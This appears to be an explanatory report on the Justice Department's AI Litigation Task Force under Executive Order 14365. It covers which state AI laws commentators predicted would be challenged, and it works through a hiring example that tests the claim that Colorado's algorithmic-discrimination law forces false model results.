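# State AI laws seen as likely targets of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

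## The executive order and the test it sets for state laws

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group of officials in the United States Department of Justice whose only job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The Attorney General created it on January 9, 2026, as President Donald Trump had instructed a month earlier in Executive Order 14365, a written directive to federal departments and agencies. The order did not specify which state laws to challenge in court, and lawyers, legislators and journalists soon began naming likely targets. Most were laws that prohibit algorithmic discrimination (unlawful bias in automated decisions about people), regulate frontier models (general-purpose AI models that take very large amounts of computing power to train) or require AI companies to publish information about their systems.

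Congress had already declined to block state AI laws itself. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget package, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Similar language in the annual defense bill failed that December, according to Simon, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*. Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. He presented it as a stopgap, saying his administration would act alone against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress set a national standard.

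### One policy sentence and three complaints

In section 2 of the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made it national policy to maintain and extend the country's "global AI dominance" by means of a single "minimally burdensome" set of national rules. A state law becomes a candidate for a lawsuit when federal officials judge it inconsistent with that policy.

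Section 1 justifies the order with three complaints about the states. The first is that state-by-state lawmaking creates a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, which start-ups in particular struggle to follow. The second is that state laws increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. Trump's example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". It is the only state law he singled out in the order. The third complaint is that some states regulate beyond their own borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

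Some of these complaints are much more useful to a government lawyer than others. State laws ordinarily differ in a federal system, and a judge cannot strike one down merely because other states wrote theirs differently. The complaint that state laws reach beyond state borders is much closer to a legal claim, because the Constitution restricts what a state may do to commerce outside it. The complaint about bias depends entirely on the factual premise that the model's output was true before the state law changed it.

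### How a law gets onto the list

Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) divides the order's plan into two stages. Agencies and government lawyers first challenge state laws using the Constitution and existing federal statutes, and broader legislation comes later.

The early stage begins at the Commerce Department. Within 90 days of the order, which meant by March 11, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce was to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws, a deadline the department missed. The evaluation has to pick out "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy sentence, and also laws that Commerce thinks it should refer to the Task Force. Whatever else it contains, it must cover two categories:

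- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way "that would violate the First Amendment or any other provision of the Constitution".

A developer here is a company that makes an AI system, and a deployer is a company that uses one. Section 4 introduces the two categories of laws with the words "at a minimum", so Commerce may also list a law that fits neither, provided it finds the law onerous and in conflict with the policy.

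Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to publish or report information. It may raise a free-speech objection because the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. Many ordinary laws compel disclosure, but the order's disclosure category covers only those that "would violate" the Constitution. A court would have to decide that question, so Commerce must reach a legal conclusion before it can list a transparency law under this heading. The category for truthful outputs has no such condition, but the difficulty there is that the order does not define "truthful".

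Section 3 lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law inconsistent with the order's policy, "including, if appropriate", those that Commerce identifies. The Task Force has therefore never needed the missing Commerce evaluation to file a lawsuit.

In Section 5, Trump told Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. Simon and colleagues explain these funds as the money left after a state has met its main construction goals. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put the amount at $21 billion and reported that the Commerce agency in charge of BEAD had postponed its guidance, also expected on March 11. Three months later, Members of Congress (2026) complained in a letter to Commerce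 that states still lacked basic guidance on the funds.

In April 2026, some Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared it could jeopardize the state's $900 million share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). At the time, the rule had not been issued, no one had sued Missouri, and the bill was not yet law.

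Trump also asked every agency to consider whether it may limit discretionary grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce theirs while the grant runs. Conflicting laws include any that the Task Force has challenged under section 3. Under that wording, a state could face a funding condition as soon as the Justice Department sues, before a judge has ruled. Simon and colleagues expected courts to examine such conditions under the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution that gives Congress its power to spend.

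The order also gives tasks to two independent agencies. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC has 90 days to open it, starting when Commerce publishes its list, so a late list delays the FCC too. The chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency would open the proceeding. FedScoop quoted him as saying, "We're open-minded on where that goes."

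The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, had to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is roughly that if a model's unaltered answer is accurate, a state that makes the company change it is making the company mislead its customers. Federal law forbids misleading customers, and it overrides state law when a company cannot obey both.

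In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed statement along these lines. It used Colorado's law as its example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is true of any state law, so the dispute is over whether this one conflicts. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* made a related criticism, that the proposal contained no meaningful argument for preemption. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC to drop the statement because, in their view, it wrongly assumes that the outputs of AI models are inherently neutral and reliable.

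### The January 9 memorandum

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up the Task Force, and the Department of Justice issued its memorandum one day before the deadline. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), is short and mostly quotes the order. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the group, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court. The Attorney General can add more members. By September 2026 the Attorney General was Todd Blanche, who opposed new AI laws, as Charles reported in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026).

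Four White House officials advise the Task Force "from time to time" on which state laws warrant a challenge: the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the President's assistants for science and technology and for economic policy, and the White House Counsel. Commerce must consult the same four about its evaluation. The White House therefore helps choose the targets, even though a department formally makes the decision.

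The memorandum names no state law. It does repeat the grounds on which the Task Force may sue, and there are three.

The Task Force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Such claims usually rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts infer from the Constitution that prevents states from discriminating against interstate trade or unduly burdening it.

The task force may argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, meaning that valid federal law displaces it. Preemption must come from a statute or from an agency rule that has the force of law under a clear grant of power from Congress, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*. This argument is awkward for the government because Congress has passed no broad statute on AI. The assignments to the FCC and the FTC look like an attempt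 to supply some of the missing federal law, though Simon and colleagues questioned whether the agencies have the statutory authority to do so.

The Task Force may also argue that a state law is "otherwise unlawful", a catch-all that leaves room for free-speech claims. The order follows that phrase with "in the Attorney General's judgment", which the memorandum omits. The omission matters little, because the Attorney General's judgment determines only whether the government sues, and a judge still decides the case.

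The two halves of the test are easy to confuse. Officials consider whether a state law fits the President's policy. A court considers only whether the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law, so even a very burdensome state law can be lawful.

(The Justice Department formed a second AI task force in November 2026. That group coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille explained in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), and it is separate from the one that challenges state laws.)

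### What counts as "minimally burdensome"

Neither the order nor any federal statute defines the phrase. The order does not cap compliance costs or the number of reports a state may require, and it exempts no company because of its size. Two officials could disagree in good faith about the same state law, and the order's text would not settle the disagreement.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress released on March 20, 2026, gives the fullest indication of what the administration means. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described it as a direct follow-up to the order. The framework is circular on burdens in general, since it asks Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" in order to secure a "minimally burdensome"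 standard. Its last part is more useful because it identifies three things that states should not do.

The White House holds that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it considers development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that bears on foreign policy and national security. It also holds that states should not unduly burden a person's use of AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

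The rule on development is by far the clearest. It doesn't depend on how heavy a state's requirements are, so even a light reporting duty would fail if it regulated how companies build models. That makes frontier-model laws vulnerable. The rule on use includes the word "unduly" again, which brings back the original problem of judging how much burden is too much.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* fairly called the four-page framework "thin on details", and it has a notable gap on frontier models. The White House wants states to leave AI development alone, but PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* pointed out that the framework does not address catastrophic risks such as AI agents running out of control. In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members tried to address both issues in a draft bill. The bill would require large developers to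 address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The framework is a request to Congress and does not bind the Task Force, whose mandate is still the undefined phrase in section 2. The framework is good evidence of which laws the White House dislikes most, but it does not indicate that those laws are invalid.

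### The exempt subjects

Section 8 of the order calls for a legislative recommendation to preempt state AI laws, but exempts laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, with other topics to be determined. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the Task Force could still challenge a state law on chatbots and children.

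The list of protected subjects in section 8 limits only the legislative recommendation that Trump's advisers were to prepare, which "shall not propose preempting" laws on those subjects. Even there, it protects only laws that are "otherwise lawful". Sections 3 and 4, on the Task Force and the Commerce evaluation, contain no exemptions. WilmerHale read the list the same way in *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025). The order therefore does not rule out a suit against a child-safety law, though one would be politically strange while the White House is telling Congress to leave such laws alone.

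The list also changed between December and March. The framework would preserve state laws "of general applicability" that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers, along with state zoning powers over where data centers go and rules for a state's own use of AI. The exemptions for fraud and consumer protection are new. For children, the order had exempted state *AI* laws, whereas a law of general applicability applies to everyone, not just AI companies. The framework also mentions "particular laws to protect children", so it is unclear whether a child protection statute written specifically for chatbots would qualify.

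### State laws stay in force

The order and the memorandum do not suspend any state law. An executive order instructs the executive branch and cannot preempt state legislation, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *Executive Order on AI*. A company facing a state enforcement action cannot use the order as a defense. Simon and colleagues advised businesses to keep complying with state law and not to count on a pause in enforcement. If a state's legislature is unwilling to change its law, the federal government needs a court ruling or a valid federal law that overrides it to stop the state from enforcing it.

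Six months after the order, Congress had stalled, but states were still legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) describes state lawmakers returning with narrower bills after governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed broader ones. The new bills dealt with how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

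## Which laws were named, by whom and on what grounds

The Commerce Department's evaluation was due by March 11, 2026, and was supposed to settle which laws were targets. Commerce had still not published it in June (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), so companies had to rely on predictions from lawyers, academics and reporters. Between the signing of the order and early March, they named nearly twenty laws in eight states as possible targets. That is a small share of state AI laws, since states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025 alone.

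The evidence for these predictions varies widely in quality. In the order, Trump described one state law, Colorado's. Two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list three laws. Almost all the other predictions are inferences from the order's two criteria, which cover laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that compel disclosure.

None of the commentators claimed to know what the Task Force was planning. When a reporter asked the Justice Department in March, it pointed to the January memorandum and declined to say more. Most of the lists come from law firms advising clients on risk. They are probably too long as a result, since a lawyer would be embarrassed to have left out a law that the government attacks, and an unnecessary warning does the client little harm.

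### The law in the order and the law that dropped out of it

Colorado's AI Act requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Because Trump criticized the act in the order, Latham & Watkins' *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025) suggested that challenging it in court "could be a priority for the Task Force". That is a reasonable inference, but the criticism appears as an example in the order's statement of purpose, and the order's instructions to officials mention no particular law.

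California nearly received the same treatment. A draft of the order, leaked in November 2025, criticized SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft as calling SB 53 "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The draft also blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for the laws in California and Colorado.

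The order Trump signed omits the draft's passage on SB 53. Latham & Watkins noticed the omission, but the employment law firm Littler described the signed order as though it still contained the passage. The White House revised the draft while many in Congress, including some Republicans, were objecting to it, so it may have cut the passage for political reasons rather than because it had changed its mind about SB 53. The draft is still better evidence than a lawyer's guess, because it shows what someone in the administration wanted the President to say.

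The White House also lobbied against state AI bills in early 2026. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), a White House memo helped kill an AI bill in Utah, and 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest pressure on states to drop bills about risks at leading AI labs. Safety advocates in Utah put up billboards criticizing David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. CBS News reported that Sacks was also one of the Task Force's White House advisers.

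Axios concluded that the frontier safety laws of California and New York would most likely come first, because the order tells Commerce to evaluate existing laws and the Utah and Florida bills had not become law.

### The letter from Evans and Langworthy

On February 19, 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked Commerce to include Colorado's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144 in its evaluation. They sent a copy of the letter to Pam Bondi, then the Attorney General.

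Evans and Langworthy objected to Colorado's act mostly on grounds of cost and clarity. They called its requirements "vague, duplicative, and technically infeasible" and cited an estimate by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that the act could eliminate 40,000 jobs by 2030 and reduce the state's GDP by more than $4 billion. They also cited Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the act with reservations and later called for a federal law to supersede state ones. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the start date from February to June 2026, which Evans and Langworthy took as an admission that the act was not ready.

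All of this might help Commerce call the act onerous, but it doesn't show that the act is unlawful. Oddly, the two representatives did not use Trump's complaint that the act could force models to produce false results.

They came closer to a legal claim with the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models. They objected that it covers any model a company builds, releases or runs even partly in New York. In their view, this makes the state a national regulator and raises serious concerns under the Commerce Clause. Their sourcing is weak. The footnote on the law's reach cites print A of the Assembly bill, not the act as signed, and the critics they quoted wrote in May 2025, seven months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act.

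Evans and Langworthy gave Local Law 144 one short paragraph. The law requires New York City employers that use AI in hiring to check their tools for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even when the tool is neutral on its face. Evans and Langworthy objected that the city requires this check "along intersectional lines", meaning for combinations such as race and sex. They acknowledged that the law is a city ordinance. The order refers only to "State AI laws", so Commerce would first have to decide that a city's rule counts.

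The letter is good evidence of what two of the President's allies in Congress wanted, but neither had any say over whom the Justice Department would sue.

### What lawyers inferred from the two criteria

The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) is the most useful of the early lists because it sorts laws by the reason they might attract attention:

- **Transparency or incident reporting:** SB 53 and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish details of their training data.
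- **Bias audits, impact assessments and other rules on algorithmic discrimination:** Colorado's act and Local Law 144.
- **State-specific standards for disclosing AI outputs or capabilities:** Utah's SB 226, a consumer protection law, and California's SB 243, on companion chatbots.

Shortly before Commerce's March deadline, Baker Botts, another law firm, named SB 53, AB 2013 and the RAISE Act as candidates for Commerce's list, along with state laws on deepfakes, chatbot disclosures and automated employment decisions. It did not predict that all of them would appear. The firm thought a list of a handful of major statutes would suggest limited ambitions, while one with scores of narrower laws would suggest a much wider campaign.

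Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, from early 2026, focused on Colorado's act and SB 53. The firm expected the Justice Department to argue that model outputs are protected speech, that AI development is inherently interstate, and that SB 53 uses an arbitrary measure of computing power to single out large American developers. It thought these arguments were not frivolous but were far from settled law.

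In *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Foundation for Economic Education, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Antoine Langrée, a graduate student, asked whether each law stays within a state's power to protect its own residents, rather than starting from what the White House disliked. They tested this by looking at how local the law's reach is and how directly it helps the state's residents.

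By that standard, they judged SB 53 and the RAISE Act most open to challenge. Both laws regulate AI labs before a model is in use in the state, and the benefit to residents is "diffuse at best". Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination might be too broad for the protection it gives Coloradans. They also had doubts about Illinois's HB 4875, which bans distributing AI-generated likenesses commercially without permission, because it could restrict speech by people far from Illinois. They thought Illinois's laws on AI in hiring were probably safe.

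Employment lawyers were much more concerned about hiring laws. The day after the executive order was signed, Fisher Phillips wrote that New York City's bias audits, Illinois's notice and anti-bias rules, and California's disclosure mandates were "directly within the EO's target zone". The firm noted that the order's exemptions do not clearly protect workplace rules. In *Whose Rules Govern the Algorithmic Boss?*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) saw a "constitutional collision course" between the Task Force and the employment rules in Colorado, Texas and Illinois. The Illinois law, HB 3773, bans AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers.

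The disagreement over Illinois is partly about what "likely target" means. Fisher Phillips was asking which laws the administration would object to, while Frazier and Langrée were asking which ones might lose in court. HB 3773 could easily be a law that the administration objects to but would struggle to defeat in court.

Fisher Phillips also listed a health care law that it expected Virginia to pass. Commerce could not have included it on its own list before it became law, which is also why Axios set aside the bills in Utah and Florida.

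Some of the other guesses do not fit the criteria well. On the day of the signing, CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* named four recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge. The Markup, which is part of CalMatters, ran the same story as *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* (2025). Two of the laws concern disclosure: AB 2013, and a requirement that AI makers give the public tools for identifying AI-generated images, video and audio. The other two restrict pricing algorithms and stop AI makers from blaming the technology when someone sues them for harm. Neither requires a model to change a truthful answer or a company to publish anything. Commerce could still list them, since the two criteria are only a minimum, but it would have to explain why they are onerous.

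BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, from January 2026, predicted that federal courts in Colorado, California and Texas "may become early testing grounds" for the Task Force. The firm's only stated reason was that these states had recently passed AI laws. Trump's complaint about Colorado hardly applies to the Texas act, which punishes only intentional discrimination, not disparate impact alone.

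Other firms also named states rather than statutes. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, expected the "most comprehensive" laws from Colorado and California to be targets and left open whether others would be. They also wondered whether the Justice Department might pick a few prominent cases and hope these would discourage other states, a strategy that would leave most of the laws in this section unchallenged. Butzel's *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) pointed to Colorado, California and New York. It also listed four kinds of law, including rules on AI-generated political content, but attributed the list only to unspecified "policy discussions".

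The most cautious firms did not predict which laws besides Colorado's would be targeted. Serafino, Stimers and colleagues (2025), in *What to Watch as White House Moves to Federalize AI Regulation*, thought only Colorado's position was clear. They said it was unclear what would happen to Local Law 144, the Illinois amendments, California's law on undisclosed bots, Tennessee's protection for voices and likenesses, and 18 state privacy laws that let people opt out of certain automated decisions. They also noted that the order gives health insurers an opening to lobby against state limits on AI in payment decisions. In March, Ropes & Gray predicted "a spate of litigation" but singled out only Colorado's law.

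### Two outlying guesses: biometric privacy and companion chatbots

In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026), Hogan Lovells lawyer Ryan Thompson named Colorado's act and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act among the most likely targets. The article gives no reason for including the Illinois act.

The Illinois act dates from 2008, long before today's AI models. A company must inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects their fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. It must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data, and it may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless.

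The act is an outlier because it regulates the collection of personal data, whether or not AI is involved, and does not require any model to change its output. The disclosures it requires are mostly to the people whose data a company wants. Thompson's choice still has some basis, because the order does not define AI, face recognition is an AI technology, and lawsuits under the act can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one over its photo-tagging feature. The act is "onerous" if the word simply means costly for technology companies.

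California's SB 243 and New York's companion law, which cover chatbots that simulate a friend or partner over many conversations, are also outliers, in their case because Morrison Foerster asked in December 2025 whether Commerce would list them but did not predict that it would. Both laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. New York requires the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California requires regular reminders for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and measures to keep sexually explicit material away from them.

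ZwillGen listed SB 243 as a likely target because AI companion laws are formally disclosure laws. But the firm also thought laws focused on protecting children were unlikely targets, and SB 243 is partly such a law. The burden is also hard to portray as heavy, since Morrison Foerster remarked that notices about AI companions were quickly becoming the industry norm, even where no law requires them.

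### The predictions compared

The table lists the predictions by date. The entries from FEE onward came after the Attorney General created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, apart from Manatt's, which has no exact date.

| Commentator | Date | Laws or kinds of law | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalMatters and The Markup | Dec. 11, 2025 | Four California laws, including AB 2013 | California has passed the most AI laws |
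| Fisher Phillips | Dec. 12, 2025 | Colorado's act; California disclosure rules; New York City bias audits; Illinois hiring rules; an expected Virginia law | Workplace rules lack a clear exemption |
| Klapper and colleagues | Dec. 12, 2025 | The broadest Colorado and California laws | Their breadth |
| Serafino and colleagues | Dec. 15, 2025 | Colorado's act; unsure about many others | Trump's criticism in the order |
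| Latham & Watkins | Dec. 17, 2025 | Colorado's act | Trump's criticism in the order |
| ZwillGen | Dec. 18, 2025 | SB 53, AB 2013, Colorado's act, Local Law 144, Utah's SB 226, SB 243 | Transparency, bias testing or state-specific disclosure |
| Morrison Foerster | Dec. 2025 | A question about SB 243 and New York's companion law | Recent state AI laws |
| FEE (Frazier and Langrée) | Jan. 16, 2026 | SB 53, RAISE Act, part of Colorado's act, Illinois's HB 4875 | Reach beyond the state, uncertain local benefit |
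| BakerHostetler | Jan. 28, 2026 | Laws in Colorado, California and Texas | Recently passed |
| Manatt | Early 2026 | Colorado's act, SB 53 | Free speech, interstate commerce, computing thresholds |
| Lee and colleagues | Feb. 12, 2026 | Employment rules in Illinois (HB 3773), Colorado and Texas | Conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy |
| Evans and Langworthy | Feb. 19, 2026 | Colorado's act, RAISE Act, Local Law 144 | Cost and vagueness; national reach; disparate-impact testing |
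| S&P Global Market Intelligence (Thompson) | Mar. 5, 2026 | Colorado's act, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | None reported |
| Axios | Mar. 6, 2026 | California's and New York's frontier laws; Colorado's act | Existing laws, not bills; Trump's criticism of Colorado |
| Butzel | Mar. 6, 2026 | Four kinds of law; Colorado, California and New York | "Policy discussions" |
| Baker Botts | Early Mar. 2026 | Colorado's act, SB 53, AB 2013, RAISE Act; deepfake, chatbot and employment laws | The order's criteria |

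All sixteen sources mention Colorado, some only to note that Trump had criticized its law. Their agreement is weaker evidence than sixteen independent judgments would be, because they all relied on the same sentence of Trump's order.

SB 53 comes next, with five commentators treating it as a target or a candidate, followed by the RAISE Act with four. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, a day after ZwillGen published its list, and more commentators might have named it if she had signed it sooner. Frontier laws appear more often in the later lists, in five of the nine from 2026 compared with only one of the seven from December.

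AB 2013 and Local Law 144 each appear on three lists, though Serafino and colleagues were unsure about Local Law 144. The Illinois hiring rules and the Texas law are each mentioned twice. SB 243 is also mentioned twice, once as a predicted target and once as an open question. The biometric privacy act, HB 4875 and Utah's SB 226 are each mentioned once.

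## Algorithmic discrimination laws and the "false results" objection

Testing Trump's claim that Colorado's AI Act "may even force AI models to produce false results" takes a close reading of the act and some arithmetic.

The act, SB 24-205, never took effect. Governor Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, with a start date of February 1, 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, then moved the date to June 30, 2026, in a special session that August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. In May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement with a start date of January 1, 2027, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). The 2024 version still matters here because it is the one that Trump attacked and that the commentators had in mind.

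### What Colorado enacted in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulates "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. Such a decision significantly affects a Colorado resident's access to, or the terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists the decision and could change the outcome. A tool that scores résumés therefore counts even when a manager makes the final choice.

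Most of what people ask chatbots falls outside this definition. A model that answers a history question plays no part in a consequential decision, so the duty to prevent discrimination does not apply to its answer.

Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a person or group because of race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. Developers and deployers must use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of it. A company that took reasonable care has met this duty even if its tool turns out to discriminate. A company that carries out the act's more specific duties is presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state attorney general can try to rebut that presumption.

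Those specific duties differ for developers and deployers:

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | Document training data, known limitations and bias testing, and pass this to deployers | Run a risk management program; complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Public statement | List its high-risk systems and explain how it manages discrimination risks | The same, plus details of the information it collects |
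| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning that a system has caused, or probably caused, discrimination | Within 90 days of discovering that a system has caused discrimination |
| Notices to people affected | None specific to high-risk systems | Notice before the decision; if it goes against them, reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal |

An impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, the data it takes in, how its performance is measured, and any risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. Appeals must allow for human review where technically feasible. The deployer's risk program must be reasonable by a recognized standard, such as the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which Trump told to list onerous state laws.

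The act exempts deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program, the assessments and reviews, and the public statement if they do not train the system on their own data and meet a few other conditions. A small employer would still owe applicants reasonable care, notices and an appeal. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026) gives the mistaken impression that such companies are exempt from all of the act's requirements.

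Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. A company has a defense if it finds and fixes a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review and otherwise follows a recognized risk framework.

Under the most contested part of Colorado's law, a company does not commit algorithmic discrimination when it uses a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could use AI to advertise a job to people who rarely apply, but the exemption would not cover picking among people who have already applied, because that does not expand the pool. The Justice Department (2026) left out the word "pool" in a press release that described an "explicit carveout for discriminatory algorithms" that advance diversity. Its objection still applies to a narrower set of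 cases, because an advertising tool that chooses its audience by race treats people differently by race, and Colorado would not count that as algorithmic discrimination.

### Disparate impact in a hiring example

A neutral rule or tool has a disparate impact if it produces worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports that when Polis signed the act, he wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He urged legislators to reconsider.

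The idea was older than Polis suggested. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. Under that statute, a gap between groups does not decide the case, because an employer can defend the practice behind it by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refused to adopt.

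In a hypothetical example, 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and a hiring model selects 50 from group A and 30 from group B for interview. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.6.

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence of adverse impact. SB 24-205 contains no ratio, so 0.8 is only a convenient goal for the example. The employer could reach it in several ways:

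| Change | Selected from A | Selected from B | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Add ten people from B | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Drop 13 people from A | 37 | 30 | 67 | 0.81 |
| Move six places from A to B | 44 | 36 | 80 | 0.82 |
| Lower the bar for everyone | 60 | 48 | 108 | 0.80 |

If the employer can add interviews, nobody in group A has to lose a place. If it has exactly 80 places, six people from A lose theirs to six people from B. The number of interviews is often flexible, but the number of jobs or university places usually is not. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department relied on such "zero-sum" situations when it joined a lawsuit against the act.

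### Which results would be false?

A hiring model typically produces a score, and the employer decides how to use it. For example, the model might score each applicant from 0 to 100 on how well they are likely to do the job, and the employer might interview everyone who scores 70 or more. The score can be inaccurate because it is a prediction, but the cut-off can't be false, even if it is unwise, because it is a decision about how many people to interview.

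In the last row of the table, the employer changes only the cut-off, lowering it from 70 to 60. The example assumes that 10 more people from A and 18 more from B have scores in that range. The ratio rises to 0.8 with every score unchanged, but the employer has to conduct 28 more interviews. This won't always work, since it depends on how many people from each group are just below the original cut-off.

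The employer could also move six places from A to B without changing the scores, by setting a cut-off of 72 for group A and 67 for group B. But then two applicants who both scored 70 would get different decisions because of their group. That is unequal treatment, though it doesn't make the model's predictions less accurate. Federal law already prohibits it in many cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate cut-offs would probably violate Colorado's act too, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination includes unlawful differential treatment of any individual, including a white applicant, on the basis of race. The act's exemption for expanding an applicant pool would fit poorly because these people have already applied.

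Trump's phrase "false results" fits best when a developer changes the model itself to produce different scores. Whether the new scores are less accurate depends on whether the old ones were accurate.

Suppose the developer trained the model on a company's past promotions, and managers there had routinely passed over people from group B. The model might predict very accurately whom those managers would have promoted, which is different from predicting who would do the job well. If 50 people in each group would do it well, and everyone the model selected is among them, the model has missed 20 good applicants from group B and none from group A. In this version, the original results are the false ones, and selecting ten of the missed applicants raises the ratio to 0.8 and halves the number of mistakes.

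Now suppose the difference is real. The job might require a license that fewer people in group B hold, so that 50 people in A and 30 in B would do it well, and the model identifies all 80. Moving six places from A to B then introduces twelve errors, because the model turns away six people who would have done well and selects six who would not. If the developer made this change by altering scores, the altered scores are false, and Trump's description is accurate.

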